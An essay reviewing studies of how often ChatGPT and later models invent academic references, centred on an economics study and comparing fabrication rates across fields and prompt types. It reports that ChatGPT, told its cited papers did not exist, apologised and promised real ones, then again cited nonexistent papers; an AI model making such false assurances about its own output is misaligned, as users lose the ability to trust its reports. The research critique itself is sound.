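# Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval's study of invented citations in ChatGPT's answers on economics

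## How the economists came to count ChatGPT's invented references

In *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, Joy Buchanan, Stephen Hill and Olga Shapoval (2024) measured how often ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, cites works that do not exist when asked about economics research. More than 30% of the citations from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, were to nonexistent works. The newer GPT-4 did only slightly better, and the answers became less reliable as the questions became more specific.

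Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval all work at Samford University's Brock School of Business, as Sofia Paglioni (2023) reported in a university news item. Their count grew out of a trial in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Buchanan and a graduate student, Will Hickman, tried using it for literature reviews and found that several of the papers it cited did not exist.

### How a language model writes a reference

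ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, called its training data, to predict what comes next. It writes answers by making such predictions one after another. As OpenAI explained in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the model learns only from examples of fluent language, and nobody marks the statements in them as true or false. Spelling and brackets follow consistent patterns, so mistakes with them disappear as models grow. But rare and arbitrary facts can't be predicted from patterns. OpenAI gives the example of pet photographs labelled with each animal's birthday, where no program, however advanced, could learn to tell the date from the picture.

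The layout of an academic reference (surname, year, title, journal, pages) hardly varies, so a model that has seen many bibliographies can reproduce it easily. The combination of author, title and year is largely arbitrary, and if the training data mention a work only a few times, the model has little to learn it from. It can still fill every field with something suitable and produce a reference that looks just like a correct one.

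Such an error is usually called a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. "Lie" fits less well, because a liar knows the truth and wants to hide it. Buchanan used that word in an early post but later wrote, in *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, that hallucinations are not intentional lies.

In early 2023 ChatGPT also had no means of checking what it wrote against outside sources before answering. By default it had access only to its training data, as SiliconANGLE noted on 23 March in *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023). The plugins connected the model to outside services, and one of them was a web browser, but OpenAI at first offered them only to a small set of users, according to its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*. For everyone else, ChatGPT answered requests for references without searching any catalogue. William Tunstall-Pedoe, commenting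 on Buchanan and Hickman's first post, explained to another puzzled reader that the references come out of the same process as the paragraphs above them.

David Smerdon, an economist at the University of Queensland, asked ChatGPT for the most cited economics paper of all time. According to a Financial Times column that The Irish Times reprinted as *Why chatbots are bound to spout bulls**t* (2023), ChatGPT named "A Theory of Economic History" by Douglass North and Robert Thomas, from the Journal of Economic History in 1969, with more than 30,000 citations. No such paper exists. Smerdon guessed at how ChatGPT had produced the reference. Highly cited economics papers often have "theory" and "economic" in their titles, and "history" is a likely next word after "a theory of economic". North was a Nobel laureate and a heavily cited economic historian, and had written a book with Thomas.

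Smerdon's guess, at least as the column gives it, doesn't account for a real book with exactly that title, *A Theory of Economic History*, which the economist John Hicks published in 1969. The model may have reproduced a title and year that appear together in its training data, then added two names that fit the subject, rather than assembling the title word by word. Nobody can tell from the answer alone which happened. In either case, each part of the reference is likely given the parts around it, and nothing in the process tests whether the whole reference is true.

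### The January 2023 post

Buchanan and Hickman described their own cases in *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist*, posted on the blog Economist Writing Every Day on 21 January 2023. They had asked ChatGPT to explain the research in experimental economics on eliciting attitudes towards risk, or finding out how willing people are to take gambles. The text of the answer sounded decent to them, and they then went through its references.

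One citation was to Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990). Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler did publish a paper that year, *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, but it is about ownership and is of no use to someone who wants to know how to elicit risk attitudes. The experimenters gave objects such as coffee mugs to a random half of their subjects, then let the subjects buy and sell them. Theory predicts that about half of the mugs will change hands, but fewer did, because people demanded much more to give up a mug than others would pay to get one.

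The answer also cited "Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large". Buchanan and Hickman had to correct the details: John Pratt wrote the paper, and it appeared in 1964. Its subject is at least close to the question. The paper (reprinted in 2013) deals with utility functions for money, which assign a value to each amount a person might have, and with how to measure risk aversion from them. The designer of an experiment may well need this theory, though it is not itself a method for finding out a given person's attitude to risk.

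A less clear case was "An Experimental Investigation of Competitive Market Behavior", which the answer credited to Charlie Plott. Buchanan and Hickman presumed that this meant Vernon Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). If so, the answer got the author and one word of the title wrong. Smith's paper is also irrelevant, since it examines whether prices in a laboratory market settle at the level that supply and demand predict. That left Busemeyer and Townsend (1993), which appeared to be relevant.

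Buchanan and Hickman called these references nonsense, which is fair enough for someone who wants a reading list on risk elicitation. But the references are an odd first example for a post about papers that don't exist, because at most one of the four citations is to a nonexistent paper, and even that one is obviously based on a real one.

The faults are of three kinds. An invented reference cites a work that does not exist. A partly wrong reference cites a real work but gets a detail wrong, such as the year, the journal or an author, as happened with Pratt's paper. An irrelevant reference can be accurate in every detail but has no bearing on the question, like the one to the paper on mugs. Searching for the title will usually expose an invented reference within minutes, and the details of a real one can be checked against the journal's own record, but somebody has to know or read a paper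 to tell that it is irrelevant. The fabrication rate, which is the share of a model's citations that are invented, therefore measures only the fault that is easiest to establish, and a list with a rate of zero could still be useless.

Counting invented references also requires a rule for borderline cases. One person might classify the Plott citation as an invention, and another as a badly mangled reference to Smith. They could also disagree about whether North and Thomas's paper is an invention or a mangled reference to Hicks.

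ChatGPT sometimes gave only correct references, as when Buchanan and Hickman asked it to summarise research in behavioural economics and it cited "Prospect Theory", by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and "Nudge", by Thaler and Cass Sunstein. Both are among the most famous works in that field. Buchanan later explained in *How ChatGPT works from geography and Stephen Wolfram* that plenty of documents cite very famous books correctly, and ChatGPT mimics those documents. On this view, the good references come from the same process as the bad ones, so a user who looks up the two best-known items on a list and finds them correct has learned little about the others. Buchanan and Hickman thought the mixture made matters worse, because real papers make the invented ones beside them more believable.

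Their last example concerned a much narrower question, how an asset's perishability relates to the occurrence of price bubbles, in which an asset trades well above its underlying value. The answer again sounded coherent, but its conclusions did not fit the theoretical predictions, and neither of the two papers it cited exists. Buchanan and Hickman told ChatGPT that the papers did not exist and asked why it had not limited itself to ones that do. The reply contained an apology and the promise of a new summary that would use only existing papers, but the two new papers it cited did not exist either.

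ChatGPT had no way to look into the matter and find its mistake, so its apology was not evidence that it had done so. In written conversation an apology often follows a complaint, and a program that continues text can produce one in response to the complaint alone. The promise was no more useful, because the model still had no list of real papers to choose from. When Buchanan and Hickman asked why ChatGPT cited papers that do not exist, they could not get a clear answer, as one would expect if the explanation is also just likely text.

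### From examples to a count

Other people were having the same problem. A reader of the post, John Novotny, wrote that ChatGPT had listed five papers on a historical event and that none of them existed. Nine days after Buchanan and Hickman, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2023), in *Why does ChatGPT constantly lie?*, reported an answer that quoted the economist Arin Dube from an article for Bloomberg. Dube had never written for Bloomberg, and the invented quotation had him arguing against wage boards, which he supports. Smith added that searching Twitter for "none of these papers exist" would turn up many similar complaints. The column with Smerdon's story also describes Galactica, a short-lived chatbot from Meta, as notorious for inventing citations.

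Stories of this sort show that the fault was common but not how common, because people pass on the answers that went wrong and forget the rest. Buchanan and Hickman had asked "when does it give good answers and when does it give garbage answers?", and a few striking conversations could not answer that question.

In *Comparing ChatGPT and Bing for a research literature review in April 2023* (2023), a post on Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan reports another attempt, this time on experimental macroeconomics, which uses laboratory experiments to study questions about whole economies. ChatGPT cited a paper by the economist John Duffy, but Buchanan checked Duffy's publications for that year and found no such paper. Buchanan had hoped to get a real piece by Duffy, "Experimental macroeconomics", from 2010. Buchanan then asked Microsoft's Bing the same question and preferred its answer, which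 linked to a relevant paper. Buchanan argues that a good search engine does not claim to know the answer and sends the user to someone who does.

This is weak evidence about search, because Buchanan put only one question to each system and the systems differed in more than one respect. The new Bing combined the ordinary search engine with GPT-4, as Mick O'Leary described in *The New Bing Does ChatGPT*, while the free ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5, so the better model may partly explain the better answer. Buchanan ends the post by remarking more generally that anyone who sets out to find a failure of AI will probably be able to find one for a long time to come.

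The obvious remedy is to choose questions without regard to how badly ChatGPT answers them. Buchanan and Olga Shapoval based theirs on the JEL categories, the lettered fields into which the Journal of Economic Literature sorts economics. The American Economic Association's *JEL Classification System / EconLit Subject Descriptors* lists 20 of them, from A (general economics and teaching) to R (urban, regional and transport economics), with Y and Z for what fits nowhere else. Each letter is divided into numbered topics. For example, C covers mathematical and quantitative methods, C9 the design of experiments, and C91 laboratory experiments on individual behaviour. Buchanan's published examples had so far all come from experimental and behavioural economics. Questions from every category would show whether the problem extended beyond those fields to others, such as law, labour, farming and economic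 history.

Buchanan and Shapoval wrote the first version of the study, "GPT-3.5 Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations", without Hill. It is dated 3 June 2023, and they posted it on SSRN, an online repository where researchers share papers, often before a journal has accepted them. In *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* (2023), on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan described the paper as only five pages long, with an appendix of more than 30 pages that reproduces ChatGPT's answers. Readers could therefore check the count by looking up the references themselves. According to another contributor to the blog, Buchanan and Shapoval also warned of a spiral in which invented references get into research papers and web pages, and the next generation of models learns from those. The Wall Street Journal covered the work that summer.

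The working paper had found mistakes in an old, free model, and a critic could fairly say that its successor, GPT-4, out since March, would avoid them. Several months after the first trial, the team ran the same prompts through GPT-4, then part of the paid version of ChatGPT. Stephen Hill joined as third author, and "ChatGPT" replaced "GPT-3.5" in the title. The American Economist had accepted the paper by December 2023 and published it in 2024, in the first issue of volume 69. Buchanan had written in June that the problem might well disappear soon and that a record of it would serve as a benchmark of progress. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025), also on Economist Writing Every Day, reports that the team reused the prompts in the spring of 2025 on models that could search the web.

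## The 2024 study: its prompts and its fabrication rates

The team wrote three prompts for every JEL category, each narrower than the last. Buchanan gave an example of each level, each from a different category, in the June 2023 post on Economist Writing Every Day that announced the working paper.

Level 1 prompts ask about a whole field. The example asks for a summary of work in "JEL category A" without describing the category, so ChatGPT could stay on the subject only if it had learned from its training data what the letter stands for. Level 2 prompts ask for a summary of work on a well-known topic within the category. For category Q (agriculture, natural resources and the environment), the topic was technological change in developing countries. Level 3 prompts ask ChatGPT to explain something more specific. For category L (industries and competition between firms), the team asked how the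 car industry is changing as the supply of electric vehicles rises.

All three examples limit the answer to fewer than ten sentences and ask for citations from published papers. The level 3 example also asks for a list with each paper's author, year and journal, so the levels differ in wording as well as breadth.

A fabrication rate describes what happens when somebody asks for references, not the share of all ChatGPT answers that contain an invented source. When Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put questions to ten newer models without asking for references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation.

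If the team used all 20 categories, it had 60 prompts. The team later gave GPT-4 the same prompts as GPT-3.5, so easier questions can't explain GPT-4's better result. Chance may still explain part of it, because ChatGPT can give different references when asked the same question again.

### The rates

Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval found that GPT-3.5 invented over 30% of its references and GPT-4 over 20%. The share of real references stayed below 90% throughout. At level 3, GPT-4 invented 43% of its references.

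In the abstract, Buchanan and colleagues describe GPT-4's improvement as slight. The rounded figures leave this open to argument, since "over 30%" and "over 20%" would fit a fall from 31% to 29% as well as one from 38% to 21%. But they do imply that GPT-4 did much better on the broader prompts than on the narrow ones. If its overall rate were 25% and each level produced the same number of references, levels 1 and 2 would average 16%, against 43% at level 3.

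A user usually gets several references at once and wants to know whether the whole list is sound. If each reference from GPT-4 at level 3 has a 57% chance of being real, independently of the others, the chance that all five references in a list are real is about 6% (0.57 to the fifth power). Even at 90%, which neither model reached, the chance would be only 59%.

The references on one list are probably not independent, though. They answer the same question, so they may all be right or all be wrong, as with the answers on behavioural economics and perishable assets in the January 2023 post on Economist Writing Every Day. Similarly, in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 had invented 1 of 10 references on immunology but 9 of 12 on lung medicine.

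This kind of clustering raises the share of wholly real lists above 6%. If half of the level 3 questions brought 90% real references and the other half 24%, the average would still be 57%, but about 30% of five-reference lists would be wholly real. Nearly all of these lists would come from the easier questions, and a user with a hard question would get fewer real references than the average suggests.

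In a later post on Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan granted that someone could read the same data in ChatGPT's favour, since "more than half of the content was good". That remark covers ChatGPT's sentences as well as its references, and for the references it agrees with the published rates, even at level 3.

### What the count leaves out

The abstract and Buchanan's posts summarize the study briefly, without giving the number of references the team checked or the rule for deciding whether one was real. Without the number, readers of these summaries can't tell how much the rates might be due to chance. The rule determines whether borderline references, such as the mangled one to Vernon Smith's paper, count as real.

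The fabrication rate also doesn't count real references that are irrelevant, which can be common. In *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature*, researchers asked ChatGPT for papers on 12 topics in kidney medicine and got 610 references. ChatGPT had invented 31% of them, close to the economists' figure for GPT-3.5, and another 7% were incomplete. Of the 378 that existed, only 60% were relevant to the topic, so about 37% of the original list was both real and relevant.

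The count also doesn't test whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. ChatGPT could cite a real paper on electric cars for the opposite of its findings, and the reference would still count as real. *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (2023) did grade how well references supported ChatGPT's answers, but 385 of the 450 references did not exist, which left few to grade.

### A larger drop in another count

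In September 2023 William Walters, a librarian, and Esther Wilder, a sociologist, published *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, which covered the same two models and found a much larger improvement. They chose 42 topics of the kind American first-year students write about, such as the purpose of Stonehenge, the health effects of e-cigarettes and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. Each prompt told ChatGPT to act as an academic researcher and write a paper of about 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources. ChatGPT wrote 84 papers in the first week of April, containing 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 invented 18% of its 414.

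That is a fall of two thirds, whereas the economists' rounded figures allow for a fall of at most a half. The two studies found nearly the same rate for GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 fabricated a far smaller share of its citations on the economists' prompts.

Two other comparisons of the same models fit this pattern. Chen and Chen (2023), in *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles*, asked the models about learning health systems, which continually use patient data to improve care. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, asked for clinical trials on the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder joint.

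| Count | Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | Economics, broad to narrow | over 30% | over 20% |
| Walters and Wilder | Student essay topics, mostly broad | 55% | 18% |
| Chen and Chen | Health systems, broad to narrow | 98% | 21% |
| Chelli and colleagues | Shoulder trials, narrow | 40% | 29% |

GPT-4's fabrication rates all lie between 18% and 30%, while GPT-3.5's range from over 30% to nearly 100%. The size of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 therefore depends mostly on GPT-3.5's rate.

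Part of the spread comes from the checking rules. Walters and Wilder accepted a reference as real if they found a work whose title and authors both matched or nearly matched, and they treated a wrong journal as only an error. Chen and Chen compared title, authors, year, volume, issue and pages, and counted any article that failed the check as fake. Chelli and colleagues called a paper hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. For example, the supposed article by North and Thomas, "A Theory of Economic History" (1969), has the title and year of Hicks's book but the wrong authors, so it counts as invented under Walters and Wilder's rule but real under Chelli and colleagues'.

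Bhattacharyya and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers, each with at least three references and their PubMed identification numbers. Of the 115 references, 47% were invented, 46% were real but partly wrong, and 7% were correct. A checker who rejected every reference with a mistake would report an error rate of 93%, close to Chen and Chen's 98%. Asking for identification numbers made mistakes more likely, because 93% of those numbers were wrong.

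However, the rule can't account for the whole gap between the economists' results and those of Walters and Wilder, who found substantive errors in 43% of GPT-3.5's real references and 24% of GPT-4's. If they had counted partly wrong references as invented, their rates would have been about 74% and 38%. The proportional fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have shrunk to a half, but GPT-3.5's rate would have been even further from the economists' figure.

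The kind of work cited doesn't explain the difference between the studies either. The economists asked for published papers, whereas the students' topics also brought references to books, which are easier to get right. GPT-3.5 invented 23% of the books it cited and 73% of the articles. GPT-4 invented 18% of the articles it cited, so the drop is larger for articles alone than for all works combined.

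The prompts are a more plausible explanation. A model asked for a ten-sentence summary with no minimum number of references can stop after a few famous works, while a long paper with at least five sources calls for more. The need for more references would raise GPT-3.5's fabrication rate most if it had learned fewer works well. This explanation doesn't fully fit the results, because GPT-3.5 ignored the minimum in 12 of its 42 papers, and GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works per paper but invented a smaller share of them.

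The breadth of the questions may explain why GPT-4 didn't improve more on the economists' prompts. Walters and Wilder avoided specialised scientific subjects, but a third of the economists' prompts were at level 3, where GPT-4 did badly. Chelli and colleagues asked only narrow questions and also found a modest fall in the fabrication rate, from 40% to 29%. Breadth can't explain GPT-3.5's low starting rate, since narrow questions should have raised it.

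Timing may also have contributed. Walters and Wilder tested both models in the same week, while the economists tested them months apart. Separating these causes would require giving both sets of prompts to the same versions of the models and checking every reference by the same rule.

All of these rates are for 2023 models. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that a later ChatGPT, tested on orthopaedic guidelines, invented 195 of 2,736 references, or 7%. Progress has been uneven, though. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 together invented 28% of 300 references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. Naser measured rates from 11% to 57% in ten models, and Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. Readers can learn little about a new model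 from an older model's rate, even when both come from the same company.

### Who counted first

In the post about the published article, Buchanan wrote that millions of researchers had noticed the problem, but wrongly claimed that "we were the only ones who quantified and reported it". Bhattacharyya and colleagues published their count on 19 May 2023, two weeks before the date on the economists' working paper, and Walters and Wilder published theirs before the final article appeared in The American Economist.

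Bhattacharyya and colleagues weren't the first either. They cite *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, which Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues had published on 11 April 2023. Athaluri and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 medical research proposals, and five researchers then searched for all 178 references in them. They could not find 28 (16%). They were lenient, accepting a reference if any part of the article turned up in a search.

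Other researchers have also credited the wrong people. Naser dates the empirical study of the problem to Walters and Wilder, who list six earlier counts, five from medicine and one from geography. Those counts covered 732 references in total, with an average fabrication rate of 51%. It would have been easy to miss other groups' work, because many were counting invented citations in the spring and summer of 2023, in journals that economists seldom read. Buchanan's statement may still be true of economics alone.

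Buchanan had made a narrower claim in June, on Economist Writing Every Day. Buchanan wrote that other people had noticed that the share of real references falls as prompts become more specific, but didn't think anyone had documented it quantitatively. That claim holds up better. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had already compared rates between prompts, but their prompts varied the branch of medicine and the angle, such as prevention or unequal access to care, and did not get narrower step by step. Chen and Chen reported in August, two months after the working paper, that narrower topics tended to bring more fake articles.

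## Whether narrower questions bring more invented references

Buchanan and colleagues found that ChatGPT became less reliable as prompts became more specific, with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Buchanan's explanation is that there is less training data on niche topics, so more of the citations are false. Buchanan adds that tests of GPT-4's knowledge of geography showed the same pattern.

If that is right, the amount written about a topic should matter more than how narrow the question is, though narrower topics usually have less written about them. A question about prospect theory is narrower than one about behavioural economics, but so many people have written about prospect theory that a model should easily produce real references. A broad question about a neglected field should bring more invented references.

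### Why a model fails to recall a rarely mentioned paper

Once the model has written the surname and the first words of a paper's title, only one continuation is likely if thousands of documents cite that paper. When only a few do, many continuations remain about equally likely, and the reference the model produces usually matches no real paper.

In the research paper behind OpenAI's account of hallucination, Adam Kalai and three co-authors worked out how often such guesses must fail. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

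The number of facts that appear only once in a model's training text indicates how many facts are missing from it. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Here that share is 20%, so about one in five further birthday statements would concern someone whose birthday is not in the text. A model that imitates the text will produce such statements about as often, and it will get nearly all of them wrong because birthdays follow no pattern.

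The theorem applies to a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, as they tend to after the first stage of training. Companies then train the model further, partly to make it hallucinate less, so the theorem doesn't set a minimum hallucination rate for a finished product like ChatGPT.

The theorem may not cover publications. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version and pointed out that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. Few papers would then appear only once, and the statistics alone would not force a model to invent any. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, because a model must store much besides article titles. Buchanan's explanation could be right either way, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

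OpenAI's paper also suggests why a model that can't recall a paper cites something anyway. Most of the tests used to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so training for high scores favours guessing. Kalai and his co-authors propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a wrong answer would lose nine points, and the same guess would lose eight points on average. Guessing probably does most harm on narrow topics, where "I know of no such paper" is more often the right answer.

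### Well-known papers and obscure ones

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether a later OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, reproduces well-known papers more accurately than obscure ones. One example shows how a model can combine parts of real references into an invented one. Asked for papers on a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent 2010 paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Niimi traced some of the authors' names to one real study, the opening of the title to another and the journal to a third.

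For the main test, Niimi asked for five recent papers on each of 20 computing topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 were partly wrong and 17 were invented.

Niimi then used each real paper's citation count on Google Scholar as a stand-in for how often the paper is mentioned in the training data. The more citations a paper had, the more closely GPT-4.1's version matched the true reference (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the count). Each tenfold increase in citations added about 0.2 to the similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match.

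Niimi also identified two citation thresholds. For papers with about 90 citations, GPT-4.1 begins to shift from assembling references to recalling them, and from about 1,200 it reproduces them almost word for word. The upper threshold is the citation count of the least cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect references, and GPT-4.1 still made mistakes with papers that had far more citations. For one with 19,612, it gave the wrong year and added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title, apparently mixing it up with similar papers.

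Titles and first authors were accurate at lower citation counts than the other details. Co-authors and journals became reliable only from about 1,000 citations, and the accuracy of the year was unrelated to the count. Niimi attributes this to people often mentioning a paper by its title and first author but rarely giving the other details outside a reference list.

The correlation covers only real papers, because invented ones have no citation count, so it measures how accurately GPT-4.1 reproduces a paper rather than when it invents one. The prompt also required a fixed data format with no explanation, so the model could not reply that it had no suitable paper to offer. Niimi did not compare broad topics with narrow ones, so extending the result from obscure papers to narrow questions is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a narrow question leaves few papers to choose from, and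 most of them will have few citations.

### Tests that changed only the topic

Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, did compare broad topics with narrow ones, using the same request for each. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each for 20 influential articles on each of 25 psychology topics, or 1,000 references in all. Most of the topics involve the Implicit Association Test, which tries to measure unconscious bias by how quickly people sort words or pictures. They sorted the topics into five levels of breadth by the number of Google Scholar results. The test itself had 43,400 results, and its use in marketing soft drinks had 189.

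GPT-3.5 invented 36.0% of the references and GPT-4 invented 5.4%. But ChatGPT sometimes replied that it knew of no such articles, and Lehr and colleagues scored each reference missing from those replies as correct. The table includes only the references that ChatGPT gave.

| Breadth | Example of a topic | Invented by GPT-3.5 | Invented by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Implicit Association Test | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
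| Somewhat broad | Implicit attitudes and the law | 17 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Moderate | Implicit gender stereotypes | 44 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Somewhat narrow | Whether implicit gender stereotypes can change | 64 of 100 | 2 of 85 |
| Narrow | The test and the marketing of soft drinks | 35 of 60 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-3.5's fabrication rate rose from about 20% on the broader topics to about 60% on the narrower ones, as Buchanan's explanation predicts. On the narrowest topics, it fell slightly, from 64% to 58%. The drop is large only if the 40 missing references are counted as correct, which lowers the rate to 35%.

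GPT-4 showed no such steady rise. Most of its invented references were on somewhat broad topics, and Lehr and colleagues suspect that one topic, implicit attitudes and the law, was responsible. On the narrowest topics, GPT-4 supplied only five of the 100 references requested.

This seems to contradict the economists, who found that GPT-4 invented 43% of its references at level 3. But Lehr and colleagues also left out conversations in which ChatGPT warned that its references might be fictional. GPT-4 gave such a warning for 145 of its 172 fictional references. Including those conversations raises its rate of invented references from 5.4% to 23%, close to the economists' overall figure, while GPT-3.5's rises only to 39%. The table therefore omits most of GPT-4's invented references, so it can't show whether they were more common on narrow topics.

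Another reason for GPT-4's low rates of invented references on narrow topics is that it cited real papers on other subjects. On the somewhat narrow topics, only 31 of its 83 real references were relevant, and on the narrowest topics none were.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, varied the amount of research on a topic and the narrowness of the question separately. They had GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, write two reviews on each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other covering only digital treatments, such as those delivered online. They kept the wording the same for each disorder. Researchers have studied depression heavily, binge eating disorder less, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, least.

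| Disorder | General review | Specialised review | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |

The share of invented references clearly depended on the disorder, but narrowing the question had a less consistent effect. Across all three disorders, the rate was 17% for general reviews and 24% for specialised ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For body dysmorphic disorder, the general reviews had the higher rate. The narrow question about depression brought far fewer invented references than the broad question about body dysmorphic disorder, as one would expect if the amount of published work matters more than how narrow the question is.

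Still, each cell of the table comes from a single answer. References within an answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the 176 references are weaker evidence than 176 independent ones would be. Another run might not reproduce the reversal for body dysmorphic disorder.

The age of a topic may matter too, since new work has had less time to spread through the training data. Erdem, Hassett and Egriboyun (2024), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Chatbots in Financial Literature*, asked for ten references on each of 15 finance topics, changing only the topic in the prompt. They counted a reference as a hallucination if its title, authors, journal or year was wrong. GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 11% on older topics and 30% on newer ones. For o1-preview, another OpenAI model, the rates were 7.5% and 37%. With so few topics, chance could plausibly explain the gap for GPT-4o (p = 0.14), but it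 explains the gap for o1-preview less easily (p = 0.04). All ten models in Naser's audit also invented more references when asked for recent works than for seminal ones.

Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval found more invented references on narrower topics, as did Chen and Chen in their study of references on health systems. Erdem and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the two results conflict.

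### What else changed at level 3

The economists changed the wording along with the topic. The level 3 prompts used "explain" where the broader ones used "summarize", and the published example, about electric vehicles, also asks for a detailed list of citations. It isn't clear from Buchanan's June 2023 post on Economist Writing Every Day whether every level 3 prompt asked for such a list.

Either change could affect the number of invented references. A model asked to summarise research starts from the papers, whereas one asked to explain why an industry is changing can produce an argument first and then add citations to fit it. Asking for a list may produce more references, including some to works the model has little information about. The electric vehicle question is also about a recent development, which may make it hard regardless of how narrow it is.

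Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic documents. The systems produced more invalid or inconsistent references when citation requirements were stricter, and more often made unsupported claims when prompts had no such requirements. Davis and Mahmoud conclude that hallucination depends on the structure of the task "rather than simply topic difficulty". This supports the objection to the economists' design only loosely, because the sample is small, averaging nine documents per system, and "invalid or inconsistent" may include partly wrong references as well as invented ones.

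In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models the same 144 questions with five versions of the prompt, then automatically checked whether the references matched real works. With the basic prompt, 23.5% of GPT-4o's references matched, but only 1.9% did when the prompt limited the publication years.

That is a very large drop, but the limit also typically restricted the model to papers from about the last five years, which its training data would seldom mention. Another version told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, but left the choice of papers open. With that version, GPT-4o's share of matched references fell only to 17.5%.

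A third version asked for a survey of related work with eight references instead of five. The share of matched references rose from 38% to 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet but fell from 9% to 2% for the small open model Qwen 2.5-14B. The effect of changing the request can therefore depend on the model, so these results cannot show how "explain" affected GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in 2023.

The format of the list probably doesn't explain the higher fabrication rate. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine models for references on 50 computing topics in eight citation styles, and the style made no measurable difference. However, every answer had to fill the same labelled fields, so the styles had little room to affect the results. Chen and colleagues also asked for 5, 10 or 15 references at a time, and the number did affect accuracy. One model got 55% of titles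 right in lists of five and 34% in lists of 15. Accuracy was highest for the first two references and then dropped sharply. If the level 3 prompts brought longer lists, length alone could have raised the fabrication rate.

Asking for full details might even have reduced the number of invented references. Lehr and colleagues found that ChatGPT had invented 62% of the references it left incomplete, but only 14% of the complete ones. They had not told it which details to include, though, so it may have left some out because it couldn't recall the paper.

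### Separating the topic from the wording

To find out how much of the effect comes from the topic, researchers would have to test every topic in both wordings. Three topics in each of the 20 JEL categories, each in two wordings, would make 120 prompts. Researchers should request the same number of references in each prompt and run it several times on the same version of the model. They should also measure how much literature each topic has, as Lehr and colleagues did, and record separately any answer stating that no papers are known.

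If about 43% of the references on level 3 topics were still invented when the prompt said "summarize" and asked for no list, the wording could not be the cause. If the rate for level 1 topics rose to a similar level under the level 3 wording, narrowness would explain little. Separating the effect of "explain" from the effect of asking for a list would take two more wordings and 240 prompts.

The economists used a prompt from each JEL category at every level, so harder fields can't explain a difference between the levels. Levels 1 and 2 can be compared more directly with each other than with level 3, because the published examples for both ask for a summary with citations from published papers. But the only rate for a single level that Buchanan quotes in the text of the posts is GPT-4's at level 3.

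The finding that narrower questions bring more invented references is fairly secure for GPT-3.5, since Lehr and colleagues found the same rise with the request held constant. It is likely but less certain for GPT-4, and narrowness alone may not account for the full 43%. Buchanan's explanation has better support than the usual summary, that specific questions get worse references, because a specific question about a heavily studied subject can get better references than a general question about a neglected one.

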